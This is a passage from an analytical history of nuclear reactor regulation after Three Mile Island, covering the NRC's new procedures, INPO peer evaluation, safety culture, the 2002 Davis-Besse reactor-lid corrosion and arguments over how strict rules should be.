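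The earlier warnings support Hopkins's view that the accident could have been foreseen. The combination of failures baffled the operators, as Perrow described, but engineers such as Michelson had already understood that the pressurizer level could be misleading. The system was also less tightly coupled than Perrow's account suggests, since the crew had more than two hours in which they could have stopped the leak by closing one valve.

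Perrow reasonably answers that investigators can find neglected warnings and bad management after almost any accident. Complex systems produce so many warnings that even a good organization will miss some. Researchers cannot test Hopkins's explanation by studying Three Mile Island alone. They would need to compare plants that had accidents with plants that did not, and to rate each plant's management without knowing which group it belonged to.

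Any accident with a constant rate above zero becomes almost certain over enough reactor-years, so calling an accident "inevitable" is not very informative either. It is more useful to ask how high the rate is and whether anyone can lower it. The Commission's claim depended on deficiencies that it wanted the industry and the NRC to correct, while Perrow expected the danger to persist after such reforms.

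American reactors had run for about 480 reactor-years by the time of the accident and have since run for more than 4,000 without another comparable one. This apparent improvement is uncertain because a single accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier rate. If the rate had never changed, the one accident would have had about an 11 percent chance (480/4,480) of falling within the first 480 reactor-years. The American record therefore gives some support to the Commission's view that reform could reduce the danger, but it doesn't rule out that the rate was always low. Much worse accidents happened elsewhere, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

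### What changed in the control room

On April 5, 1979, eight days after the accident, the NRC instructed utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to leave high-pressure injection running once it had started automatically. Operators could stop it only if the low-pressure pumps had taken over, or if it had run for at least 20 minutes and the water in the loop was at least 50°F below its boiling point. This was close to what Dunn had urged Babcock & Wilcox to tell its customers more than a year earlier.

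Under the rule, crews compared two temperatures instead of judging the cause. At 1,300 pounds per square inch, for example, a crew was not allowed to cut back injection unless the loop was at about 527°F or cooler, even if the pressurizer level was high or the crew thought the plant had no leak.

Later that year the NRC's task force on the lessons of the accident, led by Mattson, published its final report. It concluded that the main deficiency in reactor safety exposed by the accident was inadequate attention to the human element. Its recommendations on plant operation covered management, qualifications, training, emergency procedures and aids for operators, and it also proposed changes to equipment and basic safety policy. By then, the director of the division that reviewed plant systems had publicly given up the assumption that operators could only help.

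The Commission made its own proposals in recommendations A.4.c, B.5 and D.1. The NRC adopted most of their substance through its action plan and later orders.

| Recommendation | What the Commission asked for | What the NRC required |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.c | The regulator should review and approve control-room designs and study multiple failures and interactions between systems. | Every utility had to review its control room for human-factors problems. |
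| B.5 | Procedures should be clear and concise, reflect both engineering and practical experience, and help operators identify the problem. | Utilities had to rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. |
| D.1 | Instruments should show actual valve positions and the full range of reactor temperatures, and computers should clearly display key readings. | Plants had to install valve-position indicators, meters showing how close the water was to boiling, and a safety parameter display. |

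In the control-room reviews, utilities compared their panels with detailed NRC guidelines and analyzed what operators had to do in emergencies. Many corrections were simple, such as new labels, lines painted around related controls, and better positions for important gauges. These were worthwhile, but a utility could complete a long checklist of them without asking whether the control room as a whole helped a crew understand an unfamiliar accident.

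The safety parameter display gathers a few measurements on one screen so operators can quickly judge the state of the plant. It covers the nuclear reaction, core cooling, the primary loop, radioactivity and the containment building. The NRC did not require it to be "safety-related" or to keep working after a single failure. This kept it cheap enough for utilities to install with ordinary computers, but operators had to learn to manage without it in case it was not working when they needed it.

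The new procedures were the most fundamental change, because they let a crew protect the core before deciding what had gone wrong. The companies that owned each type of reactor worked together on general guidelines, which each utility adapted to its own plant. Under the guidelines for Westinghouse reactors, for instance, operators check six things in order of priority, including whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the core is being cooled and whether the steam generators can remove its heat. If one of these functions is in danger, the crew follows the instructions for restoring it, whatever the cause. Engineers can therefore write the procedures without anticipating every combination of faults.

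Operators still have to diagnose some accidents. If a steam generator tube ruptures, for example, they have to identify the affected generator so that they can isolate it. The Westinghouse guidelines therefore combine checks on safety functions with procedures for particular events.

### Whether performance improved

The loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse on June 9, 1985, nearly repeated the Three Mile Island accident, which the crew knew about. An operator who meant to start emergency feedwater pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut it off from both steam generators. He corrected the mistake quickly, but the valves did not reopen, and workers had to restore the flow by hand at the equipment. When the relief valve then failed to close properly, an operator promptly shut the block valve, and the core was not damaged.

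The new equipment helped little. According to the NRC's investigation, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the safety parameter display was out of service. The operator shut the block valve as a precaution, without looking at the sensor installed after Three Mile Island to detect flow through the relief valve. The procedure called for a drastic method of cooling the core by injecting water and releasing it through the relief valve, but the shift supervisor held off because he expected feedwater to return soon. He was right, but waiting would have left less time to cool the core if the repair had failed.

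Displays at plants other than Davis-Besse were also disappointing. When the NRC checked displays in the late 1980s, it found that many did not fully meet its requirements, although utilities had already declared them operational. The agency also inspected the new emergency procedures in 1988. It found that operators could generally use them, but that many utilities had checked them poorly against their plants' actual equipment.

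For *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994), Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis observed crews from two plants using the procedures in simulated versions of two difficult emergencies, a leak from the primary loop into a connected system and a loss of the means of removing heat. In the 38 runs, they found several cases in which crews had to work out what was happening and plan a response because the procedures did not fully address the situation, even though they were designed to reduce the need for diagnosis.

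In a later experiment in Halden, Norway, operators had more trouble handling an accident when an important clue was missing. Andreas Bye and colleagues reported the results in *International HRA Empirical Study* (2011), a test of methods for predicting human error. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced two versions of a ruptured steam generator tube. In the simpler version, radiation readings pointed to the rupture, and one crew failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator within 20 minutes. In the harder version, a broken steam line masked the rupture and the usual radiation readings were missing, and seven crews failed to isolate the generator within 25 minutes.

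With so few crews, the true failure rate in the harder version could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 77 percent. Missing the time limit also did not mean the core would have been damaged, and the experimenters had deliberately chosen a difficult scenario. But even with training and modern procedures, many of these crews struggled, as the TMI-2 crew had, when the expected sign of an accident did not appear.

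Neither experiment compared the old procedures with the new ones. Utilities changed their training, instruments and procedures over the same few years, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. The best argument for the symptom-based procedures is still that they would have prevented the crew's mistake at TMI-2, since a crew following them would have kept injection running once the water in the loop reached its boiling point.

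Human error also remained a large part of the risk. In *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), David Gertman and colleagues analyzed serious incidents at American plants in the 1990s. Where they calculated the added risk of core damage, human error accounted for an average of 62 percent of it. Latent errors, such as faulty maintenance or design work that goes unnoticed until something else fails, were about four times as common as mistakes made during the incident. Better displays and emergency procedures can help a crew recover from latent errors, but preventing them depends on engineers, maintenance workers and managers outside the control room.

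## Industry standards and safety culture as additions to compliance

To prevent latent errors, people have to look for problems before they reach the control room, and few rules can make them do that. The Kemeny Commission hoped that "an absorbing concern with safety" would. It wanted this concern in addition to strict rules and proposed several institutions to foster it.

### What the Commission's ideal requires

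The Commission did not define "absorbing concern", but its criticisms of Met Ed suggest what it meant. The company had tolerated faulty condensate polishers for 18 months, a hot tailpipe, and a control room in which dozens of alarms were always lit. A company with the right concern would have tried to explain each of these problems. It would also have looked for hazards that no rule mentioned, given someone the authority and money to deal with them, and checked that the remedy worked.

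Managers' statements are poor evidence of a concern for safety. Alliance Manchester Business School studied the culture of Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which described its own values as supportive, open-minded, fair and accountable. Only supportiveness clearly showed in how its staff treated both each other and outsiders. A utility may also fall short of its stated values, so its mission statement should carry little weight.

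An outsider learns more from what a company does when safety costs money or slows production and no rule forces it to act. They could ask how long known faults wait for repair, whether staff fix the causes of problems or only the symptoms, and what happens to an employee who asks for a delay. But engineers may postpone a repair because they have correctly judged it unimportant, so the outsider has to know the plant well enough to tell which postponed repairs mattered.

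### What happened to the proposed institutions

The Commission's boldest proposal was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the President could remove. It thought that with five leaders, nobody had clearly been in charge. Rogovin's inquiry also favored a single administrator, but four of the five NRC commissioners opposed this. There is a reasonable case for their position, because a President or an industry can influence one person more easily than five, and disagreements among commissioners tend to become public.

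President Carter kept the NRC's five commissioners but gave their chairman more power. Under a reorganization plan that took effect in October 1980, the chairman became the agency's chief executive and could act alone in an emergency. The commissioners continued to decide policy, rules and contested cases together. The plan addressed the NRC's confusion during the accident better than it addressed the Kemeny Commission's complaint that nobody was answerable for the agency's overall direction.

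The Commission also wanted a permanent committee to report at least once a year on how well the NRC and the industry were handling safety problems. Carter created a Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee in 1980, but it lapsed in 1981. Its chairman was Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, who had served on the Kemeny Commission.

Each utility was to have a separate safety group that reported to senior management and regularly examined how the plant was run. The NRC adopted a narrower version. It required applicants for new operating licenses to set up an independent group of at least five full-time engineers, but did not require this of all the plants already running.

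In 1979 the NRC set up an office to analyze operating experience, an area where the Commission and Pigford had agreed there was a gap. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, whose warning about the pressurizer had never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC abolished the office in 1999 and divided its work among other parts of the agency.

In 1989 the NRC published *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, a ten-year review of what had followed from each recommendation. Such a review can show that an office exists or that a rule is in force, but it is much weaker evidence that attitudes changed, which was what the Commission cared about most. The NRC was also reviewing its own work.

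*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), a critique by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, disputed the NRC's claim to have improved since the accident. After a two-year investigation, the group concluded that the agency had let significant safety problems remain unresolved for years, if they were ever fixed at all. How long problems stay open is a better measure of what the Commission called closure than how many recommendations the agency has acted on, though it does not by itself show how dangerous those problems were.

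### How INPO works

The Commission's call for the industry to set and police its own standards fared best. Utilities had begun to organize the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the Commission reported, and they formally founded it in December 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it, and the industry pays all its costs. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first commander of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and many of INPO's early staff also came from the nuclear navy.

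INPO's main work is evaluating plants:

1. It writes performance objectives for subjects such as operations, maintenance, engineering and management. These describe good practice, which often goes beyond what the NRC requires.
2. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at the plant. They watch crews at work, inspect equipment and question staff.
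3. The team presents its findings to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. The company says how it will correct the weaknesses, and the next team checks whether it has.
4. INPO gives the site a confidential score from 1, the best, to 4, which indicates significant operational problems.
5. The chief executives learn one another's scores when INPO brings them together each year.
6. The score also affects what the company pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly. The insurer covers property damage and replacement electricity, and requires its customers to belong to INPO.

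Because INPO's teams watch people work, they can criticize a practice that breaks no rule. Had INPO existed in 1978, a team visiting Three Mile Island could have marked down the training program even though it met the NRC's standard. INPO also accredits training and circulates accounts of incidents, usually without naming the plant. No such channel for sharing these accounts existed after the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977.

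### Why competitors police one another

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the fullest account of INPO's first years and judged its self-regulation a surprising success. His title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when they realized that an accident at any plant could bring shutdowns, new rules and public hostility for all of them. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

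Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and each of 50 other utilities $100 million, for a total of $7 billion. An improvement that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $2 million to the owner and $7 million to the whole industry. If the improvement costs $4 million, the owner has no financial reason to make it, but the other companies have good reason to insist on it.

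Peer pressure can make a company take account of the harm an accident would do to its competitors, but someone else has to represent the public. If the accident in the same example would also do $10 billion of harm to the public that the companies never have to pay for, the improvement would be worth $17 million to society. But if it cost $10 million, neither the owner nor the industry would want it.

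Rees called the arrangement "communitarian regulation". In his account, INPO gave the industry a shared idea of what a responsible operator does, and chief executives who fell short had to face their peers. Embarrassment worked because the executives were proud, met regularly and cared what they thought of one another.

Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, also shows where peer pressure can fail. INPO had criticized the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, made too little progress. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the company's top management, and the chairman and the president both left in early 1988. INPO probably helped force them out, but only after the NRC had closed the plant. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended on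 the NRC's backing.

His favorable assessment of INPO has made it a model for proposals in other industries, from offshore drilling to AI. But the assessment relies heavily on testimony from people inside the nuclear industry, and he published it eight years before the corrosion at Davis-Besse was discovered.

### What improved after 1979

American reactors ran much better in 2000 than they had in 1980. The table gives three common measures. The capacity factor is the electricity reactors produced as a share of what they could have produced at full power all year. A person-rem is a unit for adding up the radiation doses of many workers.

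| Measure | 1980 | 2000 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity factor | 56 percent | 88 percent | Damage that develops while a plant keeps running |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns a year at a typical reactor | About 7 | About 0.5 | Faults that never trigger a shutdown |
| Workers' total radiation dose, average per reactor | About 790 person-rem | About 120 person-rem | The chance of a serious accident |

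The fall in automatic shutdowns is the most relevant to accidents. Each shutdown calls on the cooling systems, and equipment or operators can fail in the process, as they did at TMI-2. If the chance of a serious mistake at each shutdown stays the same, going from seven shutdowns a year to one every two years cuts the risk from such mistakes by a factor of 14.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC introduced new rules on training, instruments and procedures in the same years, and utilities were gaining experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. Some of the worst performers also closed, which raised the averages without improving the plants that remained.

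The capacity factor had reached only 58 percent by 1985 and 66 percent by 1990, and it rose fastest in the 1990s. By the end of that decade, some states were opening their electricity markets to competition, and companies with several reactors were buying more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), associated these changes with a 10 percent increase in reactors' operating performance, mostly because plants spent less time shut down. Automatic shutdowns had already fallen sharply during the 1980s, so competition cannot explain that decline. INPO and the NRC were both pressing for fewer automatic shutdowns, and the figures do not separate their effects.

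### Secrecy

INPO does not publish its evaluations or scores. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against an arm of Public Citizen that had sought INPO reports from the NRC. The court held that the NRC could keep the reports confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material.

The argument for secrecy is that managers and workers will tell a colleague from another plant things they would not tell a regulator or a reporter. If scores were public, companies would dispute every criticism and coach their staff before each visit. This is plausible, and losing that candor would be serious, since INPO's main advantage over the NRC is that its teams can be frank about matters no rule covers.

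But secrecy also makes the claim of success hard to check, because outsiders cannot find out whether plants with poor scores later had more serious incidents, or whether a score of 1 offered any protection. INPO could let independent researchers make that comparison using scores from ten or fifteen years ago, which would embarrass few people still in their jobs. Until then, the public has improving averages and the word of insiders, which is better than nothing but falls well short of what the Commission expected from the NRC.

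*Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the NRC commissioned studies in 1982 from Battelle, a research organization, to help design a way of evaluating how well plants were managed. Demands for numbers and demonstrated correlations kept this evaluation from becoming a regulatory standard. The industry also resisted inspections of its management practices, which it considered intrusive, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO.

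As a result, the NRC enforced what it could write down and measure. It left oversight of management, which the Commission had thought at least as important, to a private body whose judgments outsiders could not see.

### From an absorbing concern to "safety culture"

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture". Its 1991 report *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4) gave the standard definition, which is the set of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals that ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

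This is close to the Commission's ideal and usefully adds that attention must match an issue's significance. A company that spends equal effort on every rule therefore does not have a good safety culture, even if it is conscientious. The group also held that following good practices mechanically was not enough. It asked individuals for a questioning attitude, careful work and open communication, and asked managers and policymakers to create the conditions for these.

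The NRC's policy statement of June 2011 defines safety culture as the core values and behaviors that come from a shared commitment to put safety ahead of competing goals. It lists nine traits:

- leaders who show their commitment to safety in their decisions
- prompt identification and correction of problems
- personal accountability
- well-planned and controlled work
- continuous learning
- freedom to raise concerns
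- communication that keeps the focus on safety
- trust and respect
- a questioning attitude

The 2011 definition is easier to apply than the 1991 one because inspectors can observe behavior and often know which goals were competing. It is also less demanding in one respect, since a company could put safety first in every conflict it noticed and still fail to notice an important hazard. The trait of a questioning attitude partly addresses this problem. The NRC expects companies to follow the policy statement but cannot penalize them for failing to, because a policy statement is not a regulation.

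### Whether surveys can measure it

Utilities assess safety culture mainly with staff surveys, interviews and observation. The surveys have some value. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (2014), Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes used answers from 2,876 employees at 63 nuclear sites, nearly every site in the country. Sites where employees gave more favorable answers tended to do better on several measures of performance, at the time and in the following year.

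This correlation does not establish that culture produced the performance. Employees at a plant with frequent breakdowns may think worse of its management because of the breakdowns. The employees were also answering questions for a study, and they may answer differently if a poor result would bring extra inspections to their plant.

An average can also hide a problem in a small but important group. Suppose a plant has 800 employees, of whom 20 are engineers responsible for particular systems. If 92 percent of the other 780 say they would feel free to report a problem, but only 5 of the 20 engineers do, the plant-wide result is still about 90 percent. A manager who looked only at that figure would be satisfied, although most of the people likely to find a serious technical fault would hesitate to mention it.

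Safety culture can therefore become one more requirement to satisfy. A company can hold workshops, run a survey, form a committee to study the results and record that it has done all this. The risk is greatest when assessors count such activities, and smaller when they trace an actual problem through the organization to find out who knew about it and what those people did. Tracing problems this way takes time and technical knowledge, and the conclusions are harder to compare between plants.

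### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

By 2002 Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977 and the loss of feedwater in 1985, had all the usual additions to compliance. It belonged to INPO and had a quality assurance department, a program for learning from other plants' experience, and a program to control corrosion.

Like other pressurized-water reactors, it used boric acid dissolved in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. The control rods entered through nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, a dome of carbon steel 6.63 inches thick. If a nozzle cracked, water could leak onto the lid, where it would boil away and leave the acid behind.

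In early March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side, which the surrounding steel should have prevented. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), they found a cavity beside it with a surface area of about 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which was about three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure, but it was holding back about 2,150 pounds per square inch.

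A summary for the Energy Department, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, notes that workers found the cavity by chance during the repair. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident and depended on its emergency cooling. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition in the year before the discovery had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

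The official ratings had not indicated the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000, grades performance indicators and inspection findings from green (best) through white and yellow to red (worst). Davis-Besse's indicators were green. In the MIT lecture *Operational Reactor Safety*, Kadak (2008) recalled that the plant had a capacity factor of 99.7 percent in 2001 and had just completed a 500-day run. The NRC rated the corrosion red after the discovery.

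The indicators were probably accurate about what they measured. One of them compared leakage from the reactor with the limit in the plant's license, but the NRC task force pointed out that a leak far below that limit, too small for the plant's systems to measure directly, could still cause severe corrosion. Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle might eat away about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, it would get through the 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months. The refueling outages in which workers could examine the lid began 22 months apart, in April 2000 and February 2002, so in the worst case the acid could eat all the way through between examinations.

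### What people at the plant knew

The damage had probably been developing for several years, and there were plenty of signs. Boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors and built up on the air coolers in the containment building. Staff put a lot of work into cleaning the coolers and changing the filters, which kept the plant running, but much less into finding the leak. In 1998, acid had completely dissolved one nut on another valve and 93 percent of a second.

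The company trained its technical staff after that incident. The course taught that red or brown deposits mean steel is corroding, and the test included a question on it. Some who took the course still did not understand what the color implied. In May 2001 an engineer from the plant gave a talk on the incident at an industry workshop and ended with the words "May your boric acid always be white!" Workers cleaning the lid in 2000 had already seen large deposits on it and left some of them there.

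The cleaning of the lid stopped because of the schedule. Other staff took the cleaning equipment away after one day without asking the engineer in charge, and managers let the plant restart although some of them knew that acid remained. The quality assurance department then praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the lid was thoroughly clean. Its auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.

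Davis-Besse no longer had the separate safety group that the Commission had wanted. The plant had formed one after the 1985 incident, but dissolved it in 2000 and gave its duties to the quality assurance department. The group had not been especially effective. In 1999 it had found problems with the plant's search for leaks but had also judged the overall response appropriate, and little seems to have changed as a result. The plant's engineering staff had also fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

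One postponed change bears directly on the old dispute about whether companies mistake compliance for safety or simply avoid expense. Engineers proposed in 1994 to cut openings in the structure above the lid so that workers could inspect and clean the lid properly. The company postponed the work at least 11 times. It said that safety did not require the change and that not all similar plants had made it, but the task force thought cost was the main reason. This supports Pigford's emphasis on incentives more than the Commission's emphasis on beliefs. Even here, incentives and beliefs are hard to separate, because managers who want to save money have a reason to persuade themselves that a repair is unnecessary.

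The NRC also had information it did not use. Its senior resident inspector learned of the deposits in spring 2000 but did not tell his supervisor or follow up, while the regional office focused on plants with worse ratings. In late 2001 the agency was preparing an order to shut down Davis-Besse by December 31 to inspect the nozzles. After the company supplied more information, the NRC let the plant run until February 16.

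Some of that information was false. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) records that the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to defer prosecution. The company admitted that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A jury convicted two people of concealing facts and making false statements. The task force had also found that the plant failed to follow its own procedures.

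Davis-Besse looked compliant but, like Three Mile Island, was not fully compliant. This is a different problem from a fully compliant plant proving unsafe. The auditors and the NRC were also less independent than they looked, because both relied largely on the company's own account of the lid's condition, and one wrong account could mislead them both. INPO's evaluators did not prevent the event either, and Kadak counted INPO among the organizations that had failed.

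### What changed afterwards

An NRC page on the *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC ordered every plant with a vulnerable lid to inspect its surface for leaks and to examine the nozzles with methods that can detect cracks before they leak. It created a clearinghouse for operating experience, five years after closing Michelson's old office. Inspectors now give more attention to problems that plants have long left unresolved, and every three years the agency checks a sample of the promises each company has made to it.

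The NRC also concluded that weaknesses in safety culture were among the root causes at Davis-Besse. From 2006 it built safety culture into the Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors look for common causes behind their findings, such as poor decisions or a reluctance to raise concerns, and the agency can ask a company with repeated problems to assess its culture. This approach draws partly on actual events rather than relying on surveys. But it depends on problems inspectors have already found, and at Davis-Besse they had missed the important one. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) set out the industry's own expectations two years after the discovery.

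Diagnosing a weak safety culture after an accident is too easy to be a good test of the concept. Investigators who know about a hole in a reactor will find bad decisions behind it, and could probably find some at a plant without a hole. Until 2002, managers at Davis-Besse believed their program for correcting problems was working well. The concept is useful to a regulator only if assessors can recognize a weak culture before they know its consequences.

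Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) was an independent study in the company's restart plan. The NRC allowed the restart in early 2004 on condition that outside organizations assess the plant every year for five years. It reviewed 20 of these assessments and in 2009 was satisfied that the company had corrected the organizational problems.

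The NRC judges other organizations' safety cultures, but doubts remain about its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credited the agency with restoring a good safety culture at several troubled plants, but argued that conditions inside the NRC were as bad as at those plants, or worse. In the group's view, NRC managers dismissed signs that employees were afraid to raise problems, just as plant owners had. The group has long criticized the agency, but its praise for the NRC's work at the plants makes this criticism more credible.

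In 2010, a year after the NRC had declared itself satisfied, workers at Davis-Besse found cracks in the nozzles of the replacement lid before the cracks could produce another cavity. They were carrying out an inspection that the NRC had made compulsory after 2002. The clearest success at the plant since then therefore came from a new rule, which would have worked whether or not the culture had improved.

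## Whether the finding calls for fewer rules, different rules or more judgement

People have used the Commission's finding to argue against rules, for better rules, and for strict rules with tougher enforcement and more thought behind them. All of them can quote the same sentences, because the Commission did not settle how much of the problem came from the number of rules, their content or the people applying them. A compulsory inspection caught the cracks at Davis-Besse in 2010, which is a problem for the argument against rules.

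### Cutting the rules

In his essay *TMI Lessons*, Devanney, an advocate of cheap nuclear power, quotes the Commission's view that a vast body of regulations draws the industry's attention away from safety. He agrees, but thinks the Commission was wrong to then ask for more regulators, procedures and paperwork. Devanney would abolish the NRC and have insurers certify reactors. He reasons that if the people responsible for a wrecked plant have to pay for it, they will work hard to prevent the next one, and that they know best how to do it.

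Devanney also describes a $4 billion claim that Met Ed brought against the NRC for failing to warn it about the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. The NRC replied that it did not certify to the industry that the industry's designs and procedures were "adequate to protect its equipment or operations". Devanney takes this as an admission that the agency has no function. A milder interpretation is that the NRC licensed plants to protect the public and left the owners to protect their own reactors. Either way, by the NRC's own account, a utility was wrong to treat its license as assurance against losing the plant.

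Devanney needs two further premises to get from the Commission's finding to abolition. The first is that society can tolerate releases of radioactivity. He puts the historical rate at about one release the size of Three Mile Island's or larger per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 25,000 large reactors he envisages would produce about six such releases a year. He thinks this is acceptable because, he argues, even Fukushima caused no detectable radiation harm to the public. His examples leave out Chernobyl, where radioactive iodine gave thyroid cancer to many people exposed as children. The Commission considered even Three Mile Island intolerable, so it would have rejected this premise.

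The other premise is that liability makes owners careful, which holds only up to the amount they and their insurers can pay. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage, the owner and its insurer can pay $5 billion between them, and the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected cost to society is $50 million a year, but the owner and insurer, who decide on precautions, bear only $5 million of it. They would lose money on a precaution that cost $20 million a year and removed the risk, even though society as a whole would gain.

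In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more generally that people become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them, and that rules meant to anticipate every hazard use up the resources this takes. The same activity can also both increase and reduce danger. Jogging, for example, raises the chance of a heart attack during the run and lowers it the rest of the time. Nichols and Wildavsky had applied this idea to reactors in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), arguing that a new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and sometimes creates a new threat.

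Some safety rules had harmful side effects. Testing requirements made utilities start their emergency diesel generators cold and at full speed so often that the tests wore out the engines, and in 1984 the NRC encouraged them to cut back on such starts. Other rules had led plants to install heavy steel restraints to stop a broken pipe from whipping about. The restraints got in the way of workers inspecting the pipes for cracks, and in 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that utilities could remove many of them.

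These are good reasons to drop particular rules that engineers can show to be harmful, but they are weak evidence that a smaller rulebook would be safer overall. Learning from small mistakes also depends on somebody telling others about them. The industry made plenty of small mistakes before 1979, including nine stuck relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants, which the company did not tell its customers about. An additional rule requiring companies to share such failures would have helped the industry learn by trial and error.

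### Replacing the wrong rules

Pigford objected more to the quality of the rules than to their number. He thought the NRC imposed too many requirements without a valid technical basis or any comparison of their value with their cost. He also thought too many of its staff had little or no experience designing or operating the equipment they regulated. In his view, the adversarial licensing process discouraged new solutions and the exchange of information between engineers on the two sides. He criticized the NRC's heavy reliance on conservative assumptions because he believed only realistic analyses could identify the actual margins of safety.

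If analysts use the worst plausible value for everything in a large pipe break, they can be confident that the plant will survive one. But they cannot tell whether a large break or a small leak deserves more attention by comparing two such analyses, because one may be much more exaggerated than the other.

Pigford's remedy would work only if experts could measure risk well enough to decide which rules are worth having. He wanted numerical safety goals, and in 1986 the NRC adopted some. One limited a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to a thousandth of the risk of death from all other accidents. Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC set a similar limit for cancer deaths. For everyday decisions, its staff use a simpler benchmark, which is that core damage should occur no more than about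 once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

The earlier calculation for stuck relief valves gave 0.003 damaged cores per reactor-year. That is 30 times the benchmark, so a goal of this kind could have exposed the problem in 1978. But the calculation assumed that a crew that missed the leak would wrongly cut back high-pressure injection 1 time in 5. An analyst who trusted operators more might have chosen 1 in 200, which gives

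0.3 × 1/20 × 1/200 = 0.000075,

and the plant passes. Given the prevailing faith in operators, the optimistic figure would have looked reasonable. With a numerical goal, engineers know how much safety to aim for, but they still have to find out whether their estimate is true.

### Keeping the rules and enforcing them

The Commission wanted strict rules. It recommended that the regulator explain how it weighed safety against cost, and favor a safety improvement unless the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. It asked for better inspections, including major unannounced ones, substantial penalties for utilities that failed to report safety information, and criteria for revoking licenses. It wanted these measures in addition to better training, independent safety groups and industry standards, which were supposed to supply the judgment.

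This position assumes that an organization can obey strict rules and still think for itself. Devanney sees a contradiction here, and he has a point, because the Commission warned that voluminous rules take up attention and then recommended measures that would add more. The Commission could answer that an inspector who asks why a tailpipe is hot uses the plant's time better than one who checks that a form is signed. But it did not explain how the regulator would get more inspectors to ask such questions without also adding more checks of paperwork.

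The 2002 Davis-Besse incident gives some support to the case for enforcement. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*, most of the 51 recommendations that followed asked the NRC to enforce its existing requirements better. Only four, including one on leak detection, suggested considering whether to raise the requirements.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the Commission had been too soft. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he argued that if the changes it wanted were really fundamental, it should have called for a halt to new plants until those changes were in place. He also complained that it had ignored citizens' access to the NRC's decisions, funding for groups that intervene in licensing, and protection for whistleblowers. Congress had given nuclear workers some protection in 1978,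 but the Commission's account of the ignored warnings suggests that Nader was right to want more ways around an unresponsive hierarchy.

Nader wrote that most members favored some kind of moratorium on construction but disagreed about the conditions for ending it. Pigford reported an eight-to-four vote against a moratorium, which is compatible with Nader's account because a majority can want a pause and still reject each particular version. According to Nader, Kemeny dismissed the idea because he thought regulators would simply declare the conditions met and lift the moratorium. Kemeny evidently expected compliance to be mistaken for safety here too. Nader did not accept this excuse, but he did not explain who would judge whether attitudes had changed, or how.

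### Three ways to regulate a reactor

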